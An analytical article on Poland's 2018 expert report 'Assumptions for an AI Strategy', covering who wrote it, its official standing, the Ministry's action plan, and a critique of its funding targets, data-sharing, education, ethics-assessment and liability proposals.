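# Poland's 2018 "Assumptions for an AI Strategy" (Założenia do strategii AI w Polsce)

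## Who wrote the document and what standing it had

The "Assumptions for an AI Strategy in Poland" (*Założenia do strategii AI w Polsce*) is a 240-page collection of expert recommendations on artificial intelligence (AI), covering data, funding, education, ethics and law. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) published it in November 2018. Four working groups of outside experts wrote most of it, unpaid, in about four months. It never had the force of government policy. It matters because in August 2019 the Ministry built a draft policy on the experts' work, and on 28 December 2020 Poland's Council of Ministers adopted the *Policy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Poland from 2020*.

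### From a European declaration to an invitation

Polish officials took up AI late and then moved quickly. Alek Tarkowski found no sign of a policy debate about algorithms in Poland before 2018. His chapter, *Poland*, appeared in a 2019 report on automated decision-making by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch.

The government had several prompts that spring. The European Commission, in *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), announced that 25 European countries had signed a joint declaration on 10 April. Karol Okoński, an under-secretary of state at the Ministry, signed for Poland. In the *Declaration Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* the governments agreed to cooperate on industrial capacity and access to public data, on labour markets and education, and on a legal and ethical framework. They also agreed to consider AI research funding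 as a matter of priority and to talk to stakeholders. They did not promise to write national strategies; the closest commitment was to review and modernise national policies "where needed". The Ministry later divided its experts along much the same lines, with a separate group for funding, though this may only reflect how the subject was usually divided in Europe that year. Also in April, Poland joined the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia in a short common position on AI that dealt mostly with the availability and security of data.

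Jarosław Gowin, deputy prime minister and minister of science, promised a Polish strategy at a technology congress called Impact'18. Science in Poland's *Expert*, a news agency report, dates the speech to May, but Tarkowski dates it to June. Gowin expected work to begin in the autumn, with technology leaders preparing the assumptions and scientists taking part. The work began in July instead, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs sent the invitations rather than Gowin's own department.

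### How the groups worked

Robert Kroplewski, Digital Affairs Minister Marek Zagórski's plenipotentiary for the information society, led the Ministry's AI team, which assigned two or three officials to each subject. Group 1 covered the data economy, Group 2 funding and development, Group 3 education, and Group 4 ethics and law.

Only Group 3 left a proper account of how it worked. The Ministry set it up on 6 July 2018 with 80 members. They answered a questionnaire, met as a full group on 6 July, 28 August, 4 September and 12 October, and worked in subgroups between the last two meetings. Individual experts sent in further opinions, and an editorial team of ten prepared the final text. Małgorzata Starczewska-Krzysztoszek of the University of Warsaw and Marta Ponikowska of the Educational Research Institute chaired the group, and both sat on the editorial team.

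Group 1 worked mainly by sending questionnaires to all its members, followed by discussion and e-mail. Its chair, Roman Szewczyk, a professor at the automation institute PIAP, is the only credited author of its seven-page report. He does not say how many members replied or record any disagreements, so readers cannot tell whether a finding had near-unanimous support or was his own judgement.

The same difficulty is more serious with Group 2's report, because it is much longer and full of numerical targets. Tomasz Huś of PZU Lab chaired the group and is again the sole author of the main text, though three other people wrote annexes. Huś credits the ideas to the whole team and says it worked top-down, first deciding what Poland should aim for and then working out what that would require. He does not record which members supported which targets.

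Group 4's chair was Sebastian Szymański, a philosopher at the University of Warsaw who had just published a book on John Rawls and theories of justice. He edited the main text with four others: a computer scientist who models road traffic, a human rights researcher from the London School of Economics, a business ethicist who also worked for an investment firm, and an adviser to the board of an IT company. Roman Bieda of the law firm Maruta chaired a legal subgroup, whose annex had 24 authors and ran to nearly a hundred pages, about two fifths of the document. The group called the annex a preliminary analysis of selected problems.

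### Who was in the room

The Assumptions opens with an incomplete list of the outside experts, giving about 180 names with their employers. It omits 17 of the 24 people who wrote the legal annex. Adding them brings the total to just under 200, which fits Tarkowski's figure of around 200.

Companies employed more than a third of the people on the list. Samsung had six, IBM and Orange four each, and Google, Microsoft, Intel and Oracle one each. The list also includes people from many small Polish software firms and AI start-ups. About 35 people came from universities, including seventeen from the University of Warsaw and only a handful from universities in other Polish cities. State research institutes were also well represented, especially NASK, which works on networks and cybersecurity and had nine people. Eight of those listed are practising lawyers or members of law firms such as Dentons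 and Wardyński, but the true number is higher because the list leaves out some lawyers.

Thirteen people on the list worked for ministries. Three of them came from the Ministry of Digital Affairs itself, which is odd for a list of external experts. Nobody came from the Ministry of Science, whose head had announced the strategy, or from the ministries responsible for health, labour or agriculture. The list also has no hospital, farming body or energy company, although Group 2 included medicine, agriculture and energy in its priority sectors.

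Civil society's representation is harder to judge because several of the many foundations and associations on the list, such as Digital Poland and Startup Poland, exist largely to connect or represent businesses. Klub Jagielloński, a think tank, sent three people, and Centrum Cyfrowe, a foundation concerned with digital rights and open culture, sent two. The absence of the Panoptykon Foundation is a real gap, since Tarkowski credits it with starting the Polish debate on algorithmic decisions. It had used a freedom of information request to obtain the scoring rules that labour offices used to sort unemployed people into categories. The ePaństwo Foundation, which was mapping public authorities' use of algorithms across the region, is also absent. Either foundation may have declined an invitation. Group 4 did have some rights expertise, because Mirosław Wróblewski, a director in the office of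 Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, helped write the legal annex.

Group 3 also said that some of its members had trade union backgrounds. No union appears beside any name on the list, while Lewiatan, an employers' confederation, appears twice. This is a lopsided balance for a group that had to advise on retraining workers whom AI would displace.

### Recommendations, white paper or strategy

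According to the header on every page, the document consists of "Recommendations prepared pro bono" (in translation) by interested communities, at the invitation and under the guidance of the Ministry. In his opening letter, Zagórski instead describes it as the work of independent experts and a solid basis for a later nationwide debate and for a strategic plan that the administration would draw up.

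The descriptions "independent" and "under the guidance of the Ministry" are in some tension. Most of the authors had no government post, and nothing suggests that officials dictated their conclusions, but the authors and the Ministry were not always separate. Maciej Groń, who directed the Ministry's international policy department, appears both as one of its experts on ethics and legislation and as an author of Group 4's legal annex.

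Group 3's editors called their part a white paper and a contribution to the draft assumptions of a government strategy. They added that members had contributed as individuals, so the text did not bind their employers, and that because the group was so large, not every conclusion reflected the view of every member. The other three groups printed no such reservation, but it would have suited their parts equally well, so the document does not reliably show what Polish experts agreed on.

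Outside the Ministry, Tarkowski stated that the Assumptions was "not an official strategy" and that the government had neither endorsed nor approved its recommendations. He sat on Group 3's editorial team, which neither his chapter nor its biographical note mentions. This hardly weakens his testimony about the document's standing, since a co-author would be more likely to exaggerate its importance than to understate it. His role matters more for his criticism of the Ministry's action plan, where he was judging what officials had done with his colleagues' work.

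In *AI Strategies in Poland*, by contrast, the international law firm CMS called the document the "AI Strategy", described the Ministry as its issuer and listed it among the results of a government initiative to regulate AI. CMS attributed views on a series of legal questions to "the Ministry", without separating what came from the 2018 experts from what came from the 2019 draft. One of these views, strong opposition to any right of ownership over machine data, was the position of Group 4 in November 2018. A client who read the CMS summary could easily have thought that position was settled government policy from the start.

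Tarkowski's description is correct. The Ministry published the document, but only as "assumptions" for a strategy. No minister or cabinet adopted the recommendations, so a ministry could ignore them without breaching a government decision. By contrast, the Council of Ministers identified the later policy on its title page as an appendix to resolution no. 196.

### The Ministry's action plan for 2018–2019

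Unlike the rest of the document, the last two pages set out the Ministry's own intentions. They contain an action plan for 2018 and 2019, divided into four areas.

| Area | What the Ministry would do |
|---|---|
| Programmes | Help the Ministry of Science design a funding programme for AI in the economy; work with the Ministry of Investment and Development to co-finance AI projects; set up a Digital Innovation Hub at NASK to coordinate a network of specialised centres |
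| Education | Support non-governmental organisations, also with money, in spreading knowledge of AI, including among senior managers; build a public education portal; promote high-technology professions and explain the benefits and dangers of AI; with the Ministry of Science, introduce a fast, certified track for students |
| Projects | Support public bodies that use AI, for example through a virtual assistant in the national qualifications register; spread the use of a digital waybill in transport and logistics |
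| Structures | Launch a virtual AI institute to link scattered research centres; create a virtual chair of AI law and ethics at the Ministry; draw up a catalogue of ethical criteria; propose legal and organisational changes to make research, prototyping and deployment easier |

The Ministry stopped short of committing to most of this. It wrote in the conditional that its actions "would include", among other things, the items in the table, and it set no budget or deadline for any of them. It explained in a footnote that other ministries might lead some of the work. The plan appeared with less than two months of 2018 left.

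The first item is the most concrete, and it depended on an agency outside the Ministry. Poland's two main public funders of research are the National Science Centre (NCN), which pays for basic research, and the National Centre for Research and Development (NCBR), which pays for applied research and development, including projects in companies. Group 1 proposed a programme of cooperation between science and business in which NCN would design the part for basic research and NCBR the part closer to deployment.

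Neither of the two funders, NCN and NCBR, has anyone on the list of experts. Dariusz Jemielniak, a management professor at Kozminski University, criticised both. He told Science in Poland that AI research in his department fitted NCN's categories poorly and had to compete in sociology, management or communication. He also thought that even NCBR's fast-track funding required so much paperwork that many businesses did better without it.

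Under the action plan, NCBR would run funding competitions for companies that wanted to apply AI in industry and public administration, particularly in health, transport and agriculture. The money would cover industrial research, experimental development and, optionally, preparation for deployment. Each project should end in a working prototype, which the company would then have to bring to market.

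Tarkowski wrote that the only AI solution in the plan was a chatbot for the qualifications register, the state's catalogue of recognised qualifications. This virtual assistant is the only specific AI system that officials mentioned, since the digital waybill listed beside it is an electronic document that needs no AI. But the plan was broader than this remark suggests. The Ministry offered the assistant as an example of a wider intention to support AI in public administration, and the NCBR competitions could have produced any number of prototypes, some of them for public bodies. Tarkowski also wrote that the plan did not include the use of automated decision-making by the administration. Officials named no such system, but they left open the possibility of one without setting any rules for it.

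The criticism holds up better on regulation. Tarkowski observed that the plan treated regulation only as a way to make support for research and deployment more effective, and the last item in the table supports this. The two main exceptions are the ethical catalogue and the virtual chair, since the Ministry wanted developers to be able to apply the criteria from the design stage onwards, but neither would have placed a legal duty on anyone. The plan gave ethics and law only a few lines, although Group 4 had just given the Ministry more than a hundred pages on them.

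The plan ends with an announcement that the Ministry was starting work with other ministries on permanent institutions, strategic assumptions and international policy. The people in charge stayed largely the same. Kroplewski directed the 2019 draft with Jan Staniłko of the Ministry of Entrepreneurship and Technology, who is also on the 2018 list of experts. In the draft's acknowledgements, the Ministry of Digital Affairs thanked the working groups for the Assumptions.

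## Recommendations on research, investment, data and skills

In Group 2's report on funding, Tomasz Huś distinguished companies that create AI products from those that only use them, and wanted Poland to have both. He made a fairly conventional case for using AI. He also argued for building it, which led him to propose national targets and design new institutions to meet them.

### Why Poland should build AI

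Group 2 chose five priority sectors: industry, medicine, transport and logistics, agriculture, and energy. It estimated that AI would be worth about 1.47% of GDP in these sectors and a further 1.18% in public administration, retail and marketing, construction and cybersecurity. Huś does not say whether the gains would recur every year, but his mention of compound interest suggests he thought so. In his summary, he restates them as 1.5 to 2.5% of additional growth a year.

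Huś gave two main reasons for building AI as well. The first was that Polish companies were collecting more and more data but analysed it poorly, so without its own AI the country would supply data to others as a raw material and buy back the finished product. He called this the "Venezuela scenario".

The second reason was jobs. In the recommendations that Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji published, Huś cited a December 2017 forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI would create about 1,280 jobs for every 1,000 it eliminated. He argued that if Poland only used AI, the losses would fall in Poland and the new jobs would appear elsewhere. He gave no country, period or occupation for the ratio, which cannot by itself show where the new jobs would be. Some would surely arise in the companies that use AI, because they need people to install and run it. Huś also pointed out that the IT revolution had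 moved jobs to India and Poland. This shows that work can migrate, but Poland won much of it by offering skilled programmers at low wages, which is the model he wanted the country to leave behind.

### The targets and their arithmetic

Group 2's first target was for Poland to be among the top 20–25% of countries that build AI, a position Huś thought matched its general economic potential. The other targets express that goal in terms of money, companies and people.

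| Target | Deadline | What the figure implies |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of about 8.3 billion złoty from building AI, 24 times the starting level | 2025 | A base of about 0.35 billion złoty and growth of about 57% a year for seven years |
| About 720 AI-building firms | 2025 | Average revenue of about 11.5 million złoty per firm |
| About 9.5 billion złoty invested in commercial AI | 2023 | About 1.9 billion złoty a year over five years |
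| About 200,000 AI specialists | 2025 | About 280 specialists per firm, and revenue of about 41,500 złoty per specialist |

The last row does not fit with the others. Revenue of 41,500 złoty a year is about 3,460 złoty a month, less than the average Polish wage in 2018, even before other expenses such as computers and offices. The figures could be reconciled if most of the 200,000 worked for companies that use AI. Huś's summary allows this reading because it refers to people who build and deploy AI, but his chapter on staff excludes people on the business side who use AI or handle its deployment. Either the revenue target is much too low or, as seems more likely, the staffing target is much too high.

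An October 2018 survey supports this. The Digital Poland Foundation's *Map of the Polish AI* (2019) counted more than 260 companies developing AI in Poland. Over half of those surveyed had AI teams of five people or fewer, and only 15% had more than 20 specialists, so most teams were far smaller than an average of 280 would imply.

The target of 720 firms looks more reachable because it is less than three times the foundation's count. But Group 2 assumed that three out of four companies would fail within five years, so adding 460 surviving firms to the existing 260 would take about 1,800 new companies, or fewer if many of them were too young to have failed by 2025. The average firm's revenue would also have to rise almost ninefold, if Huś and the foundation were counting the same sort of firm.

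The 9.5 billion złoty target would also have been hard to fund. Huś expected about 0.7 billion, or 7%, from the EU's Horizon 2020 and Digital Europe programmes and from PARP, Poland's agency for enterprise development, although his summary puts the possible EU share at up to 20%. He did not list the National Centre for Research and Development (NCBR) as a source of the 0.7 billion, but an IBM executive told the Digital Poland Foundation that it was the leading source of AI finance outside the capital markets. The gap may therefore have been smaller than Huś thought, but private investors would still have had to fill most of it. The same executive said Polish venture capital investments in AI were typically no more than 3 million złoty, so it would take more than 3,000 of them to reach the target.

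Huś recognised that the country might struggle to absorb so much capital. The planned 1.9 billion złoty a year was more than five times the sector's implied revenue in 2018.

He still called the sum modest, saying that Britain planned to spend 2.45% of its GDP on AI, more than on its armed forces, while Poland would spend about 0.5%. He had misread his source. According to the Digital Poland Foundation's *Przegląd Strategii Rozwoju Sztucznej Inteligencji na Świecie* (2018), a review of national AI strategies, Britain intended to raise its total research and development spending from 1.7% to 2.4% of GDP by 2027. Flaig reported the same target in *Ambitious industrial strategy aims to boost innovation*. According to a projection in a British government speech, *Driving up private investment into research and development*, business alone would have to spend an extra £12 billion a year to reach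 it. For AI itself, the Digital Poland Foundation listed £950 million, or roughly 0.05% of one year's British GDP.

The Polish percentage is also misleading, because it divides several years of investment, 9.5 billion złoty, by a single year's output to get 0.5% of GDP. Spread over five years, the investment is closer to 0.1% of GDP a year. Relative to the size of the economy, the Polish total was still about ten times the British sum. This comparison is rough, because the £950 million covers one government-backed programme while Group 2 was counting all commercial investment, but it does not support the claim that Poland was asking for little.

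Some of the other international comparisons are also inconsistent or unsourced. Huś writes in his summary that the number of American firms building AI doubled in one year, but in the main text he gives two years. He also cites no source for his statement that France would train a million AI specialists by 2022.

### From a university laboratory to a foreign market

Group 2 thought Poland had been funding innovation the wrong way. Companies and universities applied for public grants, earned points for meeting formal criteria and accounted for every eligible cost. Huś summed up the attitude as "if I get money, I will generate innovation", and wanted people to innovate first and earn money from the result. He noted that Poland's position in European innovation rankings had barely changed under this system.

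His alternative divided the AI economy into six "ecosystems": business, start-ups, technology, science, the state and education. Education went to Group 3. Each of the others would have a leader to coordinate its members and deal with the other leaders, with two possible leaders for technology. The main institutions were to be:

- an AI Research Centre, modelled on DFKI, the German research centre for AI, which would coordinate scattered university teams and connect them with business
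- incubators and accelerators, which would help young companies test their products
- a National AI Innovation Fund, which would invest directly in companies instead of placing money with other funds
- a Polish AI Technology Platform for computing power and software tools, and a National Data Integration Node for data
- a Government AI Development Centre, which would prepare legislation, promote AI and find uses for it in public administration.

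Detecting electricity theft, one of the 62 applications on Group 2's list, shows how the recommendations would work together. If a university team had a promising method, the Research Centre would help it find grants, first from NCN and then from NCBR or a similar funder, until the method reached level six on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Level six is roughly a prototype that works in realistic conditions. The researchers would then found a company in which the university held a minority stake. Group 2 wanted both academics and their universities to profit from commercial success, because Polish academics advanced mainly through publications. The government centre would prepare the legal rules for such companies.

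An accelerator would next find the company a business mentor and an electricity supplier willing to try the product. Pilot Maker, one of the accelerators already receiving public money, had the energy group Tauron as a partner and offered up to 200,000 złoty. After a successful trial, at level seven, the Innovation Fund would take over. It would provide capital, managers' expertise and contacts, and would buy access to data and computing power in bulk. It would also bear the risk of the system failing at a customer's company. Later it would help the firm expand abroad, and would sell or reduce its stake only once the firm was international.

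The chain addresses a weakness that Group 2 found: start-ups could not reach decision-makers in large companies, and those companies were afraid of the risk. But it fits poorly with Huś's praise for private venture capital. He wanted state-owned companies both to invest in the Fund and to buy the products of the firms it supported. A start-up could then grow considerably on orders from its own indirect shareholders without proving that anyone else wanted its product. The Fund would also need very good judgement, because it would select companies, finance them and insure their customers. Group 2 left the choice of leaders to others and supplied only a list of candidates with some basic criteria.

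Capital may not have been the main obstacle. Experts told the Digital Poland Foundation, whose staff had taken part in the working groups, that the biggest barrier was weak domestic demand. Of the companies surveyed, 73% earned at least some revenue abroad. Asked about obstacles to selling AI, 41% said potential clients did not understand their own needs, and 38% mentioned insufficient data. Group 2 proposed promoting AI to Polish businesses and using state-owned companies as early customers, but it set no target for demand.

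The groups also disagreed about loans. Huś excluded bank credit as a source of funding for early-stage companies, because banks seldom lend to start-ups and firms with mostly intangible assets have little collateral. Group 1 thought a technology credit would be the best way to finance cooperation between science and business.

### The research map

Łukasz Borowiecki and Marek Zieliński of the consultancy 10 Senses drew up a list of research topics in seven fields for the proposed Research Centre.

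| Field | Examples of proposed work |
|---|---|
| Core AI methods | Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and feedback; game playing; generative networks; learning from fewer examples |
| Language and speech | Polish and other languages of the region, translation, speech recognition and synthesis, chatbots |
| Machine vision | Video analysis, satellite and drone images, text recognition in documents, recognition of faces and emotions |
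| Medicine | Medical imaging, analysis of patient data, personalised treatment, drug design |
| Robotics and control | Self-driving cars, drones, coordination of many machines, prevention of rare accidents |
| Privacy and data security | Cryptology, biometrics, attacks that make neural networks misclassify images or sound, detection of fake video |
| Materials | Design of alloys, polymers and other molecules |

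Borowiecki and Zieliński wanted long-term public research on methods suited to Polish grammar and vocabulary, because Polish words change their endings according to their role in a sentence. Group 2 also named Polish language processing as an area where the country lacked technology or depended on foreign companies. Borowiecki and Zieliński recommended including other Eastern European languages in the research because expertise in them might attract global IT companies to Poland.

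The Assumptions says that research on a self-driving car would produce methods useful elsewhere in robotics, though it does not expect a Polish car to dominate world markets. Its research map covers almost everything that AI researchers were doing in 2018, but sets no priorities and gives no costs or team sizes. The paper presents the map only as a starting point for discussion. A Research Centre with a limited budget would have had to make the difficult choices about what to fund.

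### Who would supply the data

In Group 1's report, Szewczyk arranged his recommendations by time. He wanted companies and officials to learn by doing in the first two years. He proposed pilot projects, an NCBR programme for the data economy and a larger role for data in the National Smart Specialisations, a list public agencies use to assess funding applications. One of his examples was the official translations of European Commission documents, which public institutions already had and developers could use to train English-to-Polish translation systems.

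Over the next four years, the state would become a major customer for data-based products. Companies would gain access to scientific supercomputers, and public bodies and publicly funded researchers would add anonymised data to shared stores. Group 1 hoped that by 2030 Polish companies would have achieved lasting global dominance in selected specialisations. It did not name these specialisations, which it expected to emerge by themselves in the medium term. The goal is very ambitious given that, as Szewczyk himself wrote, opportunities and threats are hard to predict that far ahead.

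Group 1's timetable also conflicts with Group 2's. Group 1 placed a shared AI computing platform in the long term, but Group 2's start-ups would need something very similar well before 2025.

Group 1's best-known proposal was a central repository of anonymised medical records, with structured text and images. Access could be fully or partly open, depending on the policies of the groups involved and the interests of the state. *Polish researchers become leaders of the work on artificial intelligence* (2018), a short English notice from Polish Science, singled out the repository but wrongly described the experts' proposal as part of a government plan. The repository could be very valuable for training diagnostic systems. But a medical history can identify a person even without a name, especially if the disease is rare, and more open access would increase that risk. Szewczyk did not explain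 how to anonymise the records or whether patients could refuse.

He also suggested that companies receiving public money to deploy AI should have to contribute their own data to public stores. The principle is reasonable, since the public would get something back for its subsidy, but the condition could attract the wrong companies. A firm with valuable data might turn the money down, while one with poor data would lose nothing by accepting.

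Group 2 preferred to bargain. Its National Data Integration Node would give users one standard interface to public, scientific and business data, whether the data stayed on the original servers or the Node kept a copy. Access would have three levels:

- **Sandbox.** Anyone could use it free of charge. It would contain heavily anonymised samples of public, scientific and business data.
- **Laboratory.** It would contain a wider range of business data for specified purposes, such as building a prototype. Companies would pay a fee that depended on how much data they had given to the sandbox, scientists would enter through research grants, and start-ups through an agreement between the Innovation Fund and the Node.
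- **Full access.** This would cover mainly public and scientific data. Businesses would keep their complete datasets and open them only to a developer whose product they were deploying, after a successful trial.

In the electricity example, the start-up could test its code on samples in the sandbox and build a better prototype in the laboratory. It would see a supplier's complete meter records only after the supplier had agreed to install the product. This sequence is sensible because companies reveal more only as they gain confidence in the developer.

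Companies might still have refused to take part. Group 2 recognised that companies did not want to share data that gave them a competitive advantage, and that anonymising it meant extra work. The Node would advise them on anonymisation, but their main reward would be better terms for using the laboratory. That is worth little to a company that already has more data than its rivals, even though its data would be the most useful to others. A smaller firm could use the free samples and contribute nothing. The problem was smaller for the public and scientific parts of the Node, because Group 2 wanted to tie research funding to contributions and write data access rights into public contracts.

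### Four kinds of training

Group 3 addressed the supply of AI specialists. It reported that Polish specialists were learning largely from foreign universities' online courses, and that Polish start-ups and software firms placed more than 80% of their AI projects abroad, usually as subcontractors. The group sorted its recommendations by what people would do with AI.

For people creating AI, Group 3 wanted more places on computer science courses, interdisciplinary AI colleges and small grants for academics who needed to retrain. It also proposed summer placements of two to three months to help students of mathematics, physics and engineering move into AI. For people deploying AI in other industries, it proposed joint courses for IT and industry specialists. It also wanted managers to take certified training in digital transformation, either as a condition of support from EU-financed programmes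 or for extra points in the assessment.

Ordinary users needed a national strategy for digital skills, which Poland did not have. Schools would teach programming from the primary level and teach pupils that algorithms can reinforce stereotypes and discrimination. The last category was people who would have to adapt because AI might take over their work, such as staff in call centres, customer service, accounting and human resources. Group 3 thought Poland was particularly exposed because so many international companies had put their routine office work there. It recommended adult education and a system for forecasting which occupations would grow or shrink.

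Group 3 did not confirm the figure of 200,000 specialists. Its report listed a forecast of the demand for AI specialists among the studies that were not yet available. Group 2 had therefore set a precise staffing target before the education experts had any estimate to plan with.

Group 3 proposed a tax relief for training, called EDUBOX. A company that spent 10,000 złoty on training for AI development could deduct 15,000 złoty from its taxable income. At the standard corporate tax rate of 19%, this would save it 2,850 złoty instead of the 1,900 saved by the ordinary deduction. The extra 950 złoty, just under a tenth of the training cost, might persuade a profitable company to train a few more people. A start-up without profits would get no immediate benefit. Because the relief covered only training for AI development, it also offered little to workers who needed a different job, such as an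 accounts clerk.

Companies could claim the same relief on contributions to a new Polish Education Fund, which would combine public and private money. In the longer term, trainees would pay for courses with "AI knowledge tokens" recorded on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Group 3 expected this to make the spending transparent. But the Fund and an NCBR programme would finance the tokens, and they could record the same payments in an ordinary database.

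## Recommendations on ethics and law

Group 4 thought the state could remain neutral about AI itself, but not about its effects. It wanted public authorities to set ethical standards and prepare legislation before problems forced them to. In recommendations published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, the group set three objectives: protecting fundamental rights, assessing publicly funded AI projects, and creating a way to track AI's social effects in the country.

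### Demands under four values

Group 4 placed its ethical demands under dignity, freedom, equality and justice. It called dignity the main reference point for protecting the other values, but attached no specific demand to it. The group wrote that it had identified a series of challenges and then grouped them around democratic values, so the values serve mostly as headings. For example, the effect of AI on jobs appears under equality and legal liability under justice, but each could easily fit under the other heading.

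Disclosure is the main exception, because Group 4 gave a real argument for it. The group reasoned that freedom includes choosing whom to deal with, which people can't do unless they know whom they are dealing with. AI should therefore have to disclose that it is AI whenever it communicates with people. The group's legal experts thought this especially important for consumers, employees and job applicants.

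Group 4 also argued that people need a situational understanding of events, though not a technical one, to make free decisions about them. Most people cannot explain how a television remote control, an induction hob or satellite navigation works, yet they use all three without much risk. They should likewise know roughly what to expect from AI.

This standard is sensible for people who use a device but weak for people whose lives it affects. The owner of a remote control sees at once when it fails to change the channel, but an applicant whose loan is turned down by a bank's system may have no idea whether the system made a mistake. The legal experts went further and asked for access to the algorithms, ways of understanding how they reach decisions, and rules on how to contact a human and check or correct the result.

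Group 4 suggested considering limits on the binding decisions about citizens that automated systems could take, mainly in state bodies but also in other institutions with important social functions. It did not name any decision that should stay with people or define "binding". The labour offices' scoring of unemployed people shows why a definition was necessary. If a clerk approves every result, a human formally takes the decision, even if the clerk never changes anything.

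EU law already contained a similar limit. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Group 4 did not mention this article in its main text, but its legal experts recommended legislation on automating the state's dealings with citizens, which would have been the natural place to set the limits.

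The group warned that AI systems can copy the prejudices of the people who write the algorithms or select the training data. It wanted transparent mechanisms for checking the technology, and added that AI could help detect bias in human decisions. In the legal annex, Mirosław Wróblewski wrote that data can preserve existing discrimination or leave out minorities, and that a system may judge people by what others like them have done. A company that had always preferred to hire men could end up with a biased recruitment system even if its programmers had no prejudices. Neither Wróblewski nor the main text specifies who should do the checking or how large a difference between groups would count as unfair.

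### "Preventive censorship"

Under equality, Group 4 advised considering "mechanisms of preventive censorship" (in translation) for potentially harmful content on social networks and in online communication that uses AI. The group was concerned that algorithms which match content to a user's preferences could harm easily influenced people, such as children, elderly people and people with depression. The stated purpose of the censorship was to avoid filter bubbles, in which people see more and more of what they have already seen or liked.

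A person with depression may see mostly gloomy posts because an algorithm keeps selecting similar ones. Changing how the algorithm selects content would make more sense than censorship, since blocking the worst posts before publication would leave the algorithm as it was and hide those posts from everyone else. The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act takes a similar approach, requiring very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option without profiling.

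The proposal also conflicts with the group's own aims. On the same page, under justice, Group 4 wanted users to have access to valuable information covering a wide range of opinions. In the annex, Wróblewski warned that people will censor themselves if they know that AI may use their words against them, for example when they apply for a job. He argued that measures with this "chilling effect" breach Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A system that examined posts before publication would surely have the same effect.

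Article 54 of the Polish constitution is a more basic obstacle. It guarantees everyone the freedom to express opinions and to obtain and spread information, and it prohibits preventive censorship of the means of social communication, roughly the mass media. Group 4 used the constitution's term, *cenzura prewencyjna*, without mentioning the ban. Lawyers could argue about whether a social network is a mass medium. The group only recommended considering the idea, and it may have meant something milder, such as filters that parents can switch on. But a group responsible for both ethics and law should have noticed the problem and at least said who would decide what was harmful.

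### How ETAI would work

Group 4's most developed proposal was ETAI, an ethical assessment of AI projects that receive public money through grants, subsidies or preferential loans. The group reasoned that the state already influences which projects go ahead, so it should also consider how they will affect people. The assessment would have to continue during the project, because applicants often cannot predict how an AI system will turn out.

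The group described a cycle of seven stages. For example, imagine that a company has an NCBR grant to build a system that finds lung cancer in X-rays, since medical diagnosis was a field Wróblewski thought especially promising for AI. The company trains the system on images from two large city hospitals.

| Stage | What might happen in the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Debate on ethical problems | Doctors, patients and ethicists discuss whether the system may clear an X-ray without a doctor |
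| 2. Identification of risks | Assessors list missed cancers, leaks of patients' images and poor results in hospitals that supplied no data |
| 3. Assessment and grading | They rate missed cancers as the most serious risk |
| 4. Solutions | The company adds images from smaller hospitals, and a doctor checks every result |
| 5. Monitoring | In a trial, the system finds 90 out of 100 cancers in the city hospitals but only 75 out of 100 in a small one |
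| 6. "Interpellation" | A doctor or patient formally demands an explanation |
| 7. Renewed debate | The participants reconsider where hospitals should use the system |

The grant application could not have revealed the gap between 90 and 75, so Group 4 was right to want later assessments. Assessors would report new risks to the relevant public bodies, which would take preventive or corrective action, but the group did not say whether NCBR could withhold the next payment. It also did not explain what "interpellation" meant under ETAI, so it is uncertain who could ask and who would have to answer. Poles know the word mainly from parliament, where deputies use interpellations to demand answers from ministers.

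Group 4 wanted ETAI to be compulsory in every grant programme that supports AI, including pure research programmes. It named NCN, NCBR, PARP and the Foundation for Polish Science, among others. Specially hired experts would assess applications, sit on panels and return at later stages of each project. An expert ethics commission would help write the standards, support these experts and settle disputes.

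A mathematician studying how quickly neural networks learn would therefore have needed an ethical assessment, as the cancer company would. Dariusz Jemielniak was already complaining about NCBR's paperwork, and ETAI would have added to it. The group could have used its grading stage to let low-risk projects through with a short form, but it set no risk threshold. Medical projects might also have faced two reviews, since experiments on patients already needed a bioethics committee's approval.

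ETAI's bigger weakness is that it would have worked only through funding programmes. A hospital could have bought a finished foreign system with its ordinary budget without this assessment, even though the danger to patients would have been the same.

### The AI analysis centre

Group 4 also proposed a publicly funded centre for AI analysis. Its members would include researchers, officials, AI developers, other businesses, grant-giving institutions and non-governmental organisations such as watchdogs. The centre would study AI's social effects, teach, and advise the government on policy and regulation. It would also have a compulsory place on the panels that assess grant applications, audit AI projects, award certificates and investigate complaints.

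Some of these roles support each other. Complaints would show the centre where the law was failing, and audits would give its researchers information that companies do not publish. But the centre would also help write the ethical standards, assess the cancer company's application and certify its product. If a patient then complained about a missed tumour, the centre would have to investigate a system it had already approved twice.

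The company might also be a member, because Group 4 wanted the centre to be partly a trade organisation for key firms. The group proposed no separation between departments, no rules on conflicts of interest and no outside appeal. The conflict is most serious for the certificates, which would be useful only if the public trusted the centre to refuse them. Complaints would lead only to opinions and recommendations, which limits their consequences but also means that the centre could not have forced a company to change anything.

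Its work would have overlapped with that of several other proposed bodies. ETAI's ethics commission would also have set standards and assessed projects. The legal experts wanted an institute where lawyers, economists and computer scientists would study AI and the laws it required, and Group 2 wanted its Government AI Development Centre to prepare legislation. Poland could easily have ended up with four small institutions competing for the same experts.

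### Who is liable for a system that learns

According to Group 4, the law has traditionally held makers responsible for what a product does and users responsible for how they use it. Learning systems make this division less clear because the way people use them can change what the systems do.

In the cancer example, the system might keep learning from doctors' corrections after the hospital buys it, and a year later start to miss a rare kind of tumour because the doctors there often missed it themselves. The doctors' corrections caused the error, but the company designed the system to learn from them. The problem is smaller if the system stops learning before the sale or changes only through the company's updates, since the company still controls what the product does.

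The legal experts named four obvious candidates for liability: the user, the manufacturer, the software producer and the firm that put the product on the market. They thought it was hard to apply the traditional principle of fault to AI. Protecting victims seemed to require strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. But the experts worried that this could hold back innovation, and they wanted empirical research first. In the meantime, they proposed adapting the existing rules on dangerous products. They thought Poland would eventually need entirely new liability rules for AI.

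### The legal annex

The annex contains its contributors' personal, preliminary views, but some of them also appear as recommendations in the main text, occasionally word for word. For example, Dariusz Szostek, a law professor in Opole, wrote that Poland should oppose attempts to give AI legal personality, and the group's summary includes the same sentence.

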